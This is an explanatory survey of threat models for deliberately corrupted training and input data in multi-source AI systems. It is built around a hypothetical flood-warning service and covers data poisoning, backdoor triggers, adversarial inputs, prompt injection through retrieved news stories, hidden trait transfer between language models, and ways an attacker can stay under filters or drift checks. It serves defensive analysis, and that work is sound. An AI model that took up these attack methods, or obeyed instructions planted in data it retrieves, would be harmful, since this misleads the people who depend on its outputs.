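# Threat models for deliberately corrupted training and input data in multi-source AI systems

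## Where data enters an AI system with many sources

Most AI systems take in data during training and again during use, and much of it comes from parties that their operators do not control. For example, language models learn from web pages written by strangers, and a group of hospitals may train one diagnostic model on all their patients' scans. A system that combines data in this way is a multi-source system, and each website, hospital or sensor that can be corrupted as a unit is a source.

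Data sources often go wrong by accident, but someone may also corrupt them deliberately to make the system fail or give a particular answer. In a threat model, operators state what they want to protect, where data enters the system, and which adversaries they take into account. Threat models draw on research in adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

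Researchers classify attacks first by whether they happen during training or deployment. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model fits a set of examples. During deployment, the finished model receives new inputs and produces forecasts, labels or text. Corrupting training data changes the model for everyone who uses it later, while corrupting an input at deployment changes the answer to that input without changing the model.

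### An invented flood-warning service

A hypothetical flood-warning service covers one river basin. Its forecasting model trains on decades of rainfall and river-level records from ten regional agencies. Twelve gauges along the river and a camera on a bridge supply current readings. A search tool fetches news reports, and a language model that another company trained on web text uses them and the forecast to draft the warning.

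Parts of such a system already exist. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a flood-forecasting workflow for the South Yamhill River basin in the United States and tries five language models in the same role. The workflow's prediction of peak flow matched the observed peak, within a 5% tolerance, in 10 of 14 events. *Retrieving Floods without Floodlights* (2026) compares ways of finding reports of extreme weather in German news. A language model found every relevant text on floods, but even without an attacker, four in ten of the texts it picked out were not flood reports.

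Data reaches the invented service at four entry points.

| Entry point | What enters there | Stage | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected training corpora | The web text behind the language model | Training | Whoever writes or owns the pages |
| Training shared among participants | Ten agencies' records, or model updates computed from them | Training | Each agency, for its own share |
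| Live sensor inputs | Readings from twelve gauges, pictures from one camera | Deployment | Whoever can reach a device, its surroundings or its data link |
| Documents retrieved at the time of use | News reports | Deployment | Anyone whose page the search tool picks up |

Suppose gauge 7 measures the river at 3.2 metres at 6 a.m. The reading first enters the service as a live sensor input, and the service merges it with the other eleven readings. The procedure for merging several sources into one result is called the aggregation rule, which might be a mean, a median or a vote.

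By noon a local newspaper has reported the level. The search tool finds the story and passes its text to the language model, along with the question of whether to issue a warning. Fetching documents to help a model answer a question is called retrieval-augmented generation. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so the model may follow a sentence planted in a news story as a command.

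At the end of the month, the agency responsible for gauge 7 archives the reading, which becomes a training example the next time the forecasting model is retrained. The agencies can send their files to the service, which pools them. Alternatively, in federated learning, each agency keeps its files, trains its own copy of the model, and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which aggregates them. Federated learning gives a dishonest agency more room to corrupt the model, because it can make up the update directly without falsifying any records.

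Last, a crawler copies the newspaper's website, and a year or two later the story is a few lines in the training corpus of the service's next language model. The service's operators had no part in choosing that corpus and probably cannot inspect it, but they still inherit its faults. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, notes that inaccurate material can compromise both the model trained on it and any further model built on that one.

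One false number from gauge 7 could therefore pass through all four entry points, even though the attacker tampered with only one device. The number would then seem better supported than it was, because it would appear in a sensor log, an agency archive and a newspaper.

Systems that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks often feed live readings back into training because the plant's normal signals drift. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an adversary can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during training, so that the detector later misses the real attack. Under the NSA guidance, operators should hold new data and user feedback to the same security standards as the original training data.

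### The basic kinds of attack

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Poisoning attacks differ in their goals.

Availability poisoning makes the model bad at nearly everything, until people stop using it. For example, if enough of the agencies' records contain scrambled river levels, the forecasts become useless. Operators can usually see this crude attack in the ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour only on a few chosen cases, such as heavy rain over one tributary, so routine tests may not detect it. Vassilev and colleagues regard targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

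A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. An attacker who added doctored pictures to the camera model's training set might train it to report low water whenever a certain painted mark is visible on the bridge. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also put the mark on the bridge. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and inputs. They date the first one to 2017, when image classifiers in the BadNets experiments learned to associate a small patch with a label of the attacker's choice.

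An adversarial input is one altered at the time of use so that a trained system gives a wrong output, which means the attacker needs no access to training. Much of the literature calls these inputs adversarial examples and the attack evasion. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, using mathematical optimisation to work out the pattern. Criminals seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study in which investigators examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. A similar attack on the flood service might only involve putting a poster in front of the camera.

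### Why many sources cut both ways

Extra sources make cross-checking possible. The NSA guidance advises developers to rely on consensus when they use web-crawled data, for instance by accepting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. But each additional source also gives attackers another place to insert corrupted data, and Vassilev and colleagues see the scale of web training data and the diversity of its sources as a large attack surface.

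Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given gauge, independently of the others. The chance of controlling at least one of the twelve is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, compared with 1% for a service that relies on one gauge. The chance of controlling at least half of them is below one in a billion. Whether twelve gauges are safer than one therefore depends on how the aggregation rule handles a single false reading.

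Suppose each gauge measures the river's height above its normal level, and the true figure is 2 metres everywhere. If the service takes the mean, one corrupted gauge that reports 0 lowers the result to 1.83 metres, and one that reports −22 lowers it to zero. A plausibility check would catch the −22 but not the 0. If the service takes the median, the result stays at 2 metres as long as the attacker controls no more than five of the twelve gauges.

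The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the gauges are independent. If they share a password or a radio link, an attacker who gets one may get them all, and the one-in-a-billion figure no longer applies. News reports are probably even less independent, since ten stories can all repeat one press release. More sources also give no protection if no step compares them with each other. A language model given ten retrieved stories does not necessarily compare them, and one story with a planted instruction can be enough for an attack to succeed.

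### From malicious errors to web-trained models

Theorists modeled adversaries who corrupt training data well before anyone had demonstrated such an attack. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors (Extended Abstract)*, Kearns and Li (1988) studied a model that Leslie Valiant had proposed three years earlier. In this model, a learning algorithm requests examples one at a time. With some fixed probability, the example comes from an adversary who knows the algorithm's internal state, has unlimited computing power and can supply anything. Valiant had suspected that learning could survive only very low rates of such errors, and some of Kearns and Li's results supported this.

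Kearns and Li had accidental faults in mind rather than deliberate attacks. The full paper, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, mentions an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable transmission equipment and hardware errors. They assumed a malicious adversary because real faults can corrupt data too unpredictably for any milder assumption. (Vassilev and colleagues list the work among early evasion attacks, which looks like a mistake, since its errors are all in training examples.) The model is still in use. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial noise models of this type with benign ones, in which, for example, every label has the same chance of being wrong.

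Machine learning research took the idea of a human opponent from computer security. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get spam past simple filters. They object that many later papers date it to 2014, when researchers discovered that deep networks misclassify slightly altered images.

Poisoning followed in 2006, in an attack on Polygraph, a system meant to help stop internet worms. Polygraph analysed suspicious network traffic to extract a signature, a set of byte strings that a firewall could use to recognise the worm. Its designers reported that it still worked when 80% of the traffic was noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) defeated it with 50% noise. Their simulated worm sent out a decoy with each copy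 of itself. The decoy shared meaningless bytes with that copy but lacked the bytes that do the damage, so Polygraph built its signature from the wrong bytes.

Better labelling would stop this attack, because the decoys are not worms. But in the same year, Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* that an operator who verifies every training example may still end up with a bad model. Their adversary supplies only genuine worms, but adds spurious features to them that mislead the learner. Even under assumptions that favoured the defence, this attack let a worm reach 33% of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%.

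In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its label, and the filter always trained on these messages as spam. Messages filled with dictionary words trained it to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam. With 101 of them, 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. A narrower version of the attack kept a chosen email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, out of the inbox 90% of the time when the attacker was well informed about its contents.

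A corrupted fraction means little unless the reader knows what it counts. The 1% figure for the dictionary attack counts messages, which understates the attack's size because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, one version of the attack contained over six times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail combined.

Attacks outside the laboratory soon targeted systems that kept learning from incoming data. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it had been learning from Twitter users for less than 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues report that at about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter.

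Training on data from strangers became normal with language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite one estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data, and developers commonly scrape that much text from wherever they can find it. Outsiders have since gained more access to deployed systems too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that defences designed for systems that only turn an input into an output don't fully carry over to models that fetch outside data, call tools and carry out actions. For example, if the flood service's language model drafts warnings for a duty officer, the officer may catch one based on a planted news story, but that check is missing if the model sends the warnings itself.

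## Deliberate corruption and accidental error

If a river gauge reports the wrong level, someone may have tampered with it, or mud may have blocked its intake pipe. Either cause can produce the same number in the log. Engineers, security agencies and legislators all distinguish attacks from accidents, but they define the boundary differently.

### How classifications separate the two

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) combines ideas from research on reliability and on computer security. It defines a fault as the cause of a problem, an error as the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result, and a failure as incorrect service to users. In a flood-warning system with twelve gauges, mud in one gauge's pipe is a fault, the false number in the log is an error, and a missed flood warning is a failure. Many errors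 never lead to a failure, for instance because the other eleven gauges outweigh the false one.

A fault is malicious if someone introduced it to harm the system while it is in use. Other faults that people cause are non-malicious, and Avižienis and colleagues divide them by intent. Non-deliberate faults come from mistakes, such as an unnoticed typing error. Deliberate faults come from bad decisions, where people did what they meant to do but didn't realise that it would cause a fault. A deliberate fault is therefore not necessarily an attack. For example, a technician might skip a calibration to get a gauge back online before a storm, without any malice.

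Avižienis and colleagues added a class of incompetence faults, separate from accidents, for harmful mistakes by people or organisations that lack the competence for the job. They conceded that it may take a board of inquiry or a court to recognise such a fault.

An outside fault, such as an attack, can usually do harm only if the system already contains a weakness, or vulnerability, and most vulnerabilities are honest mistakes or compromises. If the flood service's developers chose the mean because it is accurate in ordinary conditions, an attacker can later exploit that non-malicious decision. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to radiation that enters a device because the device lacks shielding.

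Fifteen years later, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) listed 11 intentional and 6 unintentional failures of AI systems. A failure is intentional if an active adversary is trying to subvert the system. The unintentional failures include noisy or tilted images and conditions that differ from those in testing. None of the six is an accidental error in the training data, so the list has no accidental counterpart to data poisoning. The omission is odd because such errors can easily happen, for example when an agency archives a year of readings in the wrong units.

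For each intentional failure on their list, Siva Kumar and colleagues note whether the attacker breaks a technical rule about access. In seven of the eleven, including poisoning and adversarial inputs, the attacker does not. The attackers who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, only needed to be Twitter users. Similarly, an agency that sends false records to the flood service is using its own account for its intended purpose. Passwords and firewalls do not stop this, so the service has to check the records themselves.

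Other authors set their scope by practical need. Vassilev and colleagues leave out design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The NSA and its partners cover both in one guide, and their chapter on maliciously modified data also deals with missing metadata, statistical bias and unintended duplicates. They observe that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or through malice, and many of the checks they recommend apply to both. A cryptographic hash, for example, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes whether a hacker or a failing disk alters the file.

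Safety engineers sometimes exclude attacks from the start. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out a method for showing that an autonomous system is safe, separates robustness to malicious attacks from robustness to natural variation such as sensor noise. In its example of a railway track detector, the developers may argue that attacks are not relevant to the use case, but a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application must approve the argument. The paper does not list security expertise as a requirement, which seems a mistake because the team has to judge what an attacker would find worth doing.

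### Errors and attacks in EU law

The EU AI Act deals with errors and attacks in separate paragraphs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Technical redundancy, such as backup plans, is one way to do this. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system performs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

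Neither paragraph clearly covers a dishonest agency. Its false records are not errors in the ordinary sense, and the service authorised it to send records. A court could well read the clause on data poisoning as covering insiders, because the clause does not mention authorisation, but the paragraph's opening sentence suggests otherwise.

The terminology is also unsettled. The article covers robustness in its paragraph on errors and cybersecurity in its paragraph on attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, uses "robustness" in this context to mean a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert it, and discusses non-adversarial robustness elsewhere. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which earlier research had largely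 neglected.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, kept the wording of Article 15 but changed when it takes effect. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The regulation also makes the distinction between error and attack more important for compliance. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will automatically count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its requirements on errors and faults.

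### Why the distinction changes the mathematics

Suppose each of the twelve gauges has an independent random error, typically 10 cm and as often too high as too low. The errors partly cancel, so the mean is typically off by 10/√12, or about 3 cm. If an attacker makes two of the gauges read 3 metres too high, those two errors do not cancel, and the mean rises by 2 × 3/12 = 0.5 metres.

Adding gauges reduces the random error but not the attacker's effect. With 1,200 gauges, the random error of the mean falls to about 0.3 cm, but if the attacker still controls one gauge in six, the mean is half a metre too high. This shift equals the corrupted fraction, α, multiplied by the average amount the attacker adds.

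The median of twelve readings is the midpoint between the sixth and seventh in order of size. Two false readings at the top move that midpoint up by one place among the honest readings, which lie close together. The shift is the same whether the false readings are 3 metres too high or 30. The figures below assume that the honest errors are normally distributed.

| What happens to the twelve gauges | Effect on the mean | Effect on the median |
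|---|---|---|
| Independent random errors of about 10 cm | Typically off by 2.9 cm | Typically off by 3.4 cm |
| Two gauges also read 3 m too high | Rises by 50 cm | Rises by 2.5 cm on average |
| Two gauges also read 30 m too high | Rises by 5 m | Rises by 2.5 cm on average |
| Five gauges also read 3 m too high | Rises by 1.25 m | Rises by about 11 cm on average |
| Six gauges also read 3 m too high | Rises by 1.5 m | Rises by 1.5 m on average |
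| All twelve read 3 m too high | Rises by 3 m | Rises by 3 m |

Nothing in this table depends on intent. Two gauges that break by accident can distort the mean as badly as two that an attacker controls, but an attacker can wait for a dangerous flood, while accidental failures rarely coincide with one. If each gauge is broken on 1% of days, independently of the others, two or more are broken together on about 0.6% of days. If a dangerous flood comes on one day a year, it coincides with such a failure about once in 160 years.

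An attacker can also choose which data to corrupt. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicted doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, from patient data. Making 8% of the training data malicious changed the predicted dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A clerk who mistyped 8% of the records would be very unlikely to produce the most damaging entries.

Coordination stops the false readings from cancelling, but an accident can have the same effect. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that causes errors in several components at once. A faulty software update could likewise make all twelve gauges read 3 metres too high. The calculation that gave 3 cm requires independent errors, and accidental errors may not be independent.

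Accidental errors are less likely to resemble the work of an attacker who adapts to the defence. Suppose the service discards any reading more than 30 cm from the median and takes the mean of the rest. This rule removes the reading of a broken gauge that is 3 metres too high, and it rarely removes one from a working gauge. An attacker who knows the rule can make two gauges report 29 cm above the median, which raises the mean by almost 5 cm. The filter still prevents about 90% of the damage, but it will never detect this attack.

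The same problem affects a rule of thumb in the NSA guidance on data drift, which is a change in the statistical properties of a system's inputs over time. The guidance advises operators that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. But an attacker who raises a river gauge's readings by 1 cm a day adds 3 metres in 300 days, and this looks like a slowly shifting riverbed. Accidents can also be abrupt. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which raises every value by about 60% at once. The rule may help operators catch a clumsy attacker, but they can't use it to rule out an attack when a change is slow.

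### Cases on the boundary

Artists who object to AI companies using their work can use tools such as Nightshade to alter an image slightly before posting it. People see almost no difference, but the change makes the image harder for AI systems to learn from. If the artist only wants to keep a style from being copied, the objective is hard to call malicious. If the artist hopes that the model will malfunction, the alteration meets Avižienis and colleagues' definition of a malicious fault, even if the cause is good. The altered file is the same in both cases. The artist also breaks no access rule, because the company's own crawler collects the image.

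Other campaigns state their aim openly. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that began in January 2026. It offers website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty computer code. On the project's website, its members call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", so the harm is deliberate even though the motive is to protect people.

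*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, August 2026) reports that a Reddit group about data poisoning had 46,000 followers, although it had started only in January. According to the article, misinformation groups of this kind once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages retrieved when the question is asked, so the cause may have been a planted document rather than poisoned training data. Such groups matter to a threat model because thousands of separate accounts can push the same falsehood. An operator who counts each account as an independent source will badly underestimate what they can do together.

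Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, notes that one common definition of poisoning leaves out motive, and that the motive need not be criminal. He doubts, however, that poisoning is a meaningful form of resistance to the exploitation of creative work. A protest against a chatbot could also do more damage elsewhere because, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the large AI companies filter their data, while hospitals, banks and government agencies often train on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The flood service might train on poisoned text aimed at somebody else, so it cannot rule out an attack just because it has no enemies.

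A negligent supplier may behave like an adversary without wishing anyone harm. Suppose an agency stops cleaning its gauges to save money. This is a deliberate, non-malicious fault, a kind that Avižienis and colleagues say is commonly caused by economic trade-offs. Now suppose the agency also learns which readings trigger an inspection and edits its files to avoid them. It still only wants to save money, but its errors now depend on the service's checks. A statistical test designed for random mistakes will miss these errors, as it would miss an attacker's.

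A hijacked source can publish false data even if its owner is honest. A local newspaper may have reported river levels accurately for twenty years before someone breaks into its website, or buys its web address after the registration lapses. If a weak password let the attacker in, the password is a non-malicious fault, while the false story the attacker publishes is a malicious one. The newspaper's good record makes the attack more effective if the service gives extra weight to sources that were right in the past. Because the owners didn't lie, the service can readmit the newspaper once they regain control, which would be unwise with a source that had lied.

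Model collapse looks most like poisoning without a poisoner. It happens when developers train generative models, which produce text or images, on the output of earlier models, and quality declines over the generations. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in each round as a mixture:

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ pₜ

Here D₀ is the distribution of human data, pₜ is the distribution of the current model's output, and λₜ is the share of model output in the mixture.

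In the extreme case, λₜ = 1, there is no human data after the first round. Suppose 1 in 100 flood reports in the original data describes a dam failure, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If its successor trains on 100 reports drawn at random from its output, the chance that none of them mentions a dam failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once dam failures have disappeared, no later model can learn about them. If the process repeats often enough, only one kind of report remains. When each round includes enough human data, the rare cases keep returning. Xie and Hu report that the loop stays safe as long as λₜ is below a limit that depends on the task.

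Xie and Hu distinguish collapse from poisoning mainly by its cause. Poisoners craft samples to compromise a model, whereas collapse comes from statistical and approximation errors that build up over successive rounds of training. The symptoms can overlap. Collapse affects rare cases early, while performance on common ones may even improve. After either collapse or a targeted attack, a flood model could perform well in routine tests and still fail in an extreme storm.

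The remedies overlap less. One proposal is for AI developers to add a hidden watermark to their models' output so that others can filter it out of training data. This can help against collapse because many people who publish AI text have no reason to remove the watermark, but it can't catch false text that a poisoner writes by hand. Recycled text may also spread an attack to more models. Xie and Hu discuss experiments in which one model passed on a trait, such as a preference for owls, to another through generated data unrelated to that trait. This worked only when both models came from the same base model. They warn that malicious traits could spread this way even after developers filter the data.

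### Should intent matter to a designer?

There is a good case for ignoring the distinction between deliberate corruption and accidental error. The flood service has to combine its readings within minutes, long before anyone could find out why gauge 7 is wrong. A guarantee against every possible corruption of up to five gauges also holds when five gauges break by accident. Kearns and Li modelled accidental faults as malicious for much the same reason.

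A worst-case guarantee, however, covers only accidents that stay within its limits. An attacker might corrupt a few gauges completely, while an accident often affects all of them. A bad software update to all twelve gauges makes the median wrong. In a drought, the gauges and the median can all be right, and the forecasting model may still fail because the river's conditions are outside the range of its training data. A designer who has prepared for attackers still has to prepare separately for these failures.

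Worst-case design also reduces accuracy when there is no attacker. The median's typical error is then 3.4 cm, compared with 2.9 cm for the mean. The mean would be about as accurate as the median with only eight or nine of the twelve gauges. Half a centimetre hardly matters on a river, but true readings that look false are a larger problem. If a cloudburst raises one tributary by 3 metres, the two gauges there will differ from the other ten just as two corrupted gauges would. The median will barely move, and the service may miss a real flood. The twelve numbers alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, whatever aggregation rule the service uses. It would need other evidence, such as rainfall radar or a call to someone near the river.

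Whether protection is worth these drawbacks depends on how likely an attack is, so intent matters at least when designers decide how many corrupted sources to plan for. Developers of a railway detector may reasonably decide that nobody has much to gain from fooling it, but that judgment can become outdated. For example, a river gauge that nobody would bother to attack becomes a more attractive target once insurers start paying claims based on its readings.

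Intent matters most after a failure. If mud blocked the pipe, a technician can clean it and the service can correct the affected readings. If someone tampered with the gauge, operators also have to preserve evidence, change passwords, check the other gauges and recheck older data from the same source. They should expect the attacker to study the repair and try again. Legal responsibility may also differ between a vandal, a negligent agency and an unlucky one. The best compromise is probably to choose aggregation rules without assuming an innocent cause, and to keep enough records for investigators to establish the cause.

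### What incident counts can tell

It is hard to judge how likely an attack is from the number of past incidents that were malicious. Siva Kumar and colleagues list 11 intentional and 6 unintentional kinds of failure, but these numbers do not show how often each kind occurs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study of a phishing detector that comes closer to a measured share. About 2% of the samples that investigators examined were adversarial examples. The share in a flood service's data could be much lower, because phishing detectors face criminals every day. But the investigators examined only samples that had made the detector uncertain, so they would have missed an attack that fooled it completely.

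Unresolved cases also make the malicious share hard to estimate. Suppose a register holds 100 incidents, of which investigators have traced 5 to attackers and 35 to accidents, leaving 60 unexplained. The malicious share could be anything from 5% to 65%. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives 12.5%, which is right only if attacks are as easy to recognise as accidents. Attacks by protesters who post their successes on Reddit are easier to recognise than most accidents, but an attacker who wants one flood warning to fail has good reason to make the failure look accidental, as if mud had fouled the sensor.

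## What an adversary model specifies

An adversary model specifies what an attacker can do and know, precisely enough for someone to prove or test a claim about the system. For a system that relies on twelve river gauges, this includes how many gauges the attacker can reach and whether the attacker can see the other readings. Every adversary model covers the same set of attributes, and a claim of safety holds only for the values specified.

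### Goal, stage and capability

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by what they violate. An availability attack keeps people from getting timely, reliable service, and an integrity attack makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy attack extracts confidential information about the training data or the model. For generative models they add misuse, which means getting around developers' restrictions on harmful uses. Against the flood service, an attacker might try to slow the language model down during a storm, suppress one warning, recover the addresses of residents whose reports were in the training data, or get the model to write scam messages that look like official alerts.

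These labels are too broad to test. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study of attacks on federated learning, also records which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. An attacker who wants any error on any day has a different task from one who wants the forecast for one tributary to be too low.

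The stage field records when the attacker acts. A choice between training and deployment is often too coarse, because developers train language models in several rounds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the attacker separate permission for each round. If the flood service trained its language model further on old warnings, an attacker might be able to corrupt those warnings but not the web text used in the earlier round.

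Capability covers what the attacker can change or do. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for predictive AI, which outputs labels or numbers rather than new text or images.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example in the flood service |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training examples | An agency sends false river records |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters, directly or through false updates | An agency in federated learning makes up its update |
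| Testing data control | Change inputs at deployment | Someone tampers with gauge 7 |
| Label limit | Supply training examples without choosing their labels | Someone posts doctored pictures of the bridge, which the service's staff then label |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm's code or a library it uses | A volunteer alters an open-source library |
| Query access | Send inputs and see the outputs | A resident tries many addresses on a public forecast page |

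The label limit is really a restriction, one that applied to the attackers of the SpamBayes filter. The list also leaves out quantities, so control of training data might mean one record or a million.

### What the attacker knows

Adversary models usually describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or gray-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, design and settings. Vassilev and colleagues' definition also includes its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send queries and see the answers. A gray-box attacker's knowledge is anywhere in between.

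These terms hide large differences. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, pointed to two papers with "black-box" attackers. One attacker knew every feature of the model, meaning every measured property that it takes as input, while the other saw only raw data. Their FAIL model replaces the single term with four entries:

- Features: which of the model's inputs the attacker knows. They might know that the flood model uses rainfall and river levels, but not that it uses soil moisture.
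- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method and the trained parameters.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has, for instance because six of the ten agencies publish their archives.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Leverage is the power to change features rather than a kind of knowledge, but it limits what the attacker can do with the knowledge it has. Suciu and colleagues note that features the attacker cannot change sometimes cancel out the effect of those it can. For example, an agency that reports falsely low river levels cannot change the rainfall radar data, and a model that also receives data showing heavy rain may still forecast a flood.

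Suciu and colleagues used these entries to look for assumptions that earlier work had left unstated. One defence for spam filters, which discarded training emails that reduced accuracy, relied on attackers not knowing the training set. Suciu and colleagues got past this defence with an attack that did not require that knowledge.

FAIL has no separate entry for knowledge of the defence. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker knows the training data, the features and the model, but not which defence the victim uses. An attack that succeeds without this knowledge is more worrying. But if a defence is tested only against attackers who lack it, the result is less reassuring, because a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

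### Budget and stealth

The budget limits how many examples the attacker can add, how many queries they can send, or how much money they can spend. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) supports such limits because real attackers face them, and because an attacker without limits can usually defeat every defence, so a test would reveal little.

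A stealth constraint is what the attacker must do to avoid notice. For poisoning, Suciu and colleagues measure stealth by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's. If the bridge camera's model is right 90% of the time before an attack and 88% afterwards, the ratio is about 0.98, and the attacker might need to keep it above a figure like that.

A filter is part of the system under test, not a stealth constraint on the attacker. If the flood service discards readings more than 30 cm from the median, the attacker can still send any number. An adversary model that allowed only readings within 30 cm of the honest ones would exclude an attacker who controls seven of the twelve gauges and can move the median itself, making the filter discard the honest readings.

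### Adversaries as functions

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversary as a function from clean data to corrupted data. The learning algorithm receives the corrupted data without knowing what has changed. This definition alone allows the adversary to replace everything, so a useful model also specifies T(D), the set of all corrupted datasets that the adversary may produce from a clean dataset D.

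Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use two kinds of permitted set. Suppose each training example pairs a measurement xᵢ, such as rainfall, with an answer yᵢ, such as the river level that followed. Under bounded changes, the adversary picks up to n examples and may alter each one only slightly:

|x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ν

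The tildes mark corrupted values, and ε and ν are the largest permitted changes. Under arbitrary replacement, the adversary removes a set S of up to n examples and puts the same number of invented ones, S̃, in their place:

D̃ = (D \ S) ∪ S̃, with |S| = |S̃| ≤ n

In both cases, the worst attack is the permitted dataset that does the most harm after training:

max J(M(D̃)) over all D̃ in T(D)

Here M is the training procedure and J measures the harm, for example by counting the floods that the trained model misses. Sosnin and colleagues compute this maximum exactly for small linear models. Because replacement keeps the number of examples constant, the result does not cover an attacker who adds records without deleting any.

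The two permitted sets call for different defences. In an archive of 10,000 river levels between 0 and 10 metres, an attacker who may change every level by up to 5 cm can shift both the mean and the median by up to 5 cm. An attacker who may instead replace 100 of the levels with any values in that range can shift the mean by up to 10 cm, but can push the median no further than about the 51st percentile of the genuine levels. The median therefore protects well against a few wild records but gives no protection against a small change to all of them. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that some earlier guarantees covered only small changes to every example. Such a guarantee does not cover an agency that invents a hundred records.

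### When the attacker has won

Cryptographers define security through games. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes the usual parts of such a game. A challenger sets the system up honestly, the adversary interacts with it through a fixed list of permitted actions, and a rule determines whether the adversary has won. If the task is to tell which of two messages the challenger encrypted, the system is secure when no adversary does noticeably better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time.

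*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes poisoning in the same form, as a game. The victim collects clean data, the attacker flips some of the labels, and the victim trains a model on the result. The attacker wins if the model gives one chosen test case the label the attacker wanted.

Villa and colleagues extend the idea to language models and agents. Their game has settings that control what the attacker can do, including seeing the trained model, adding training data, adding material to the model's input and sending queries. A rule φ defines which results are acceptable for a given prompt and its accompanying material, and the attacker wins by causing an unacceptable one. A further rule excludes trivial wins. For example, an attacker who supplies all the training data could teach the model that elephants fly, but this would reveal no weakness in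 the system.

The game also subtracts ordinary failures:

Advantage = Pr(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

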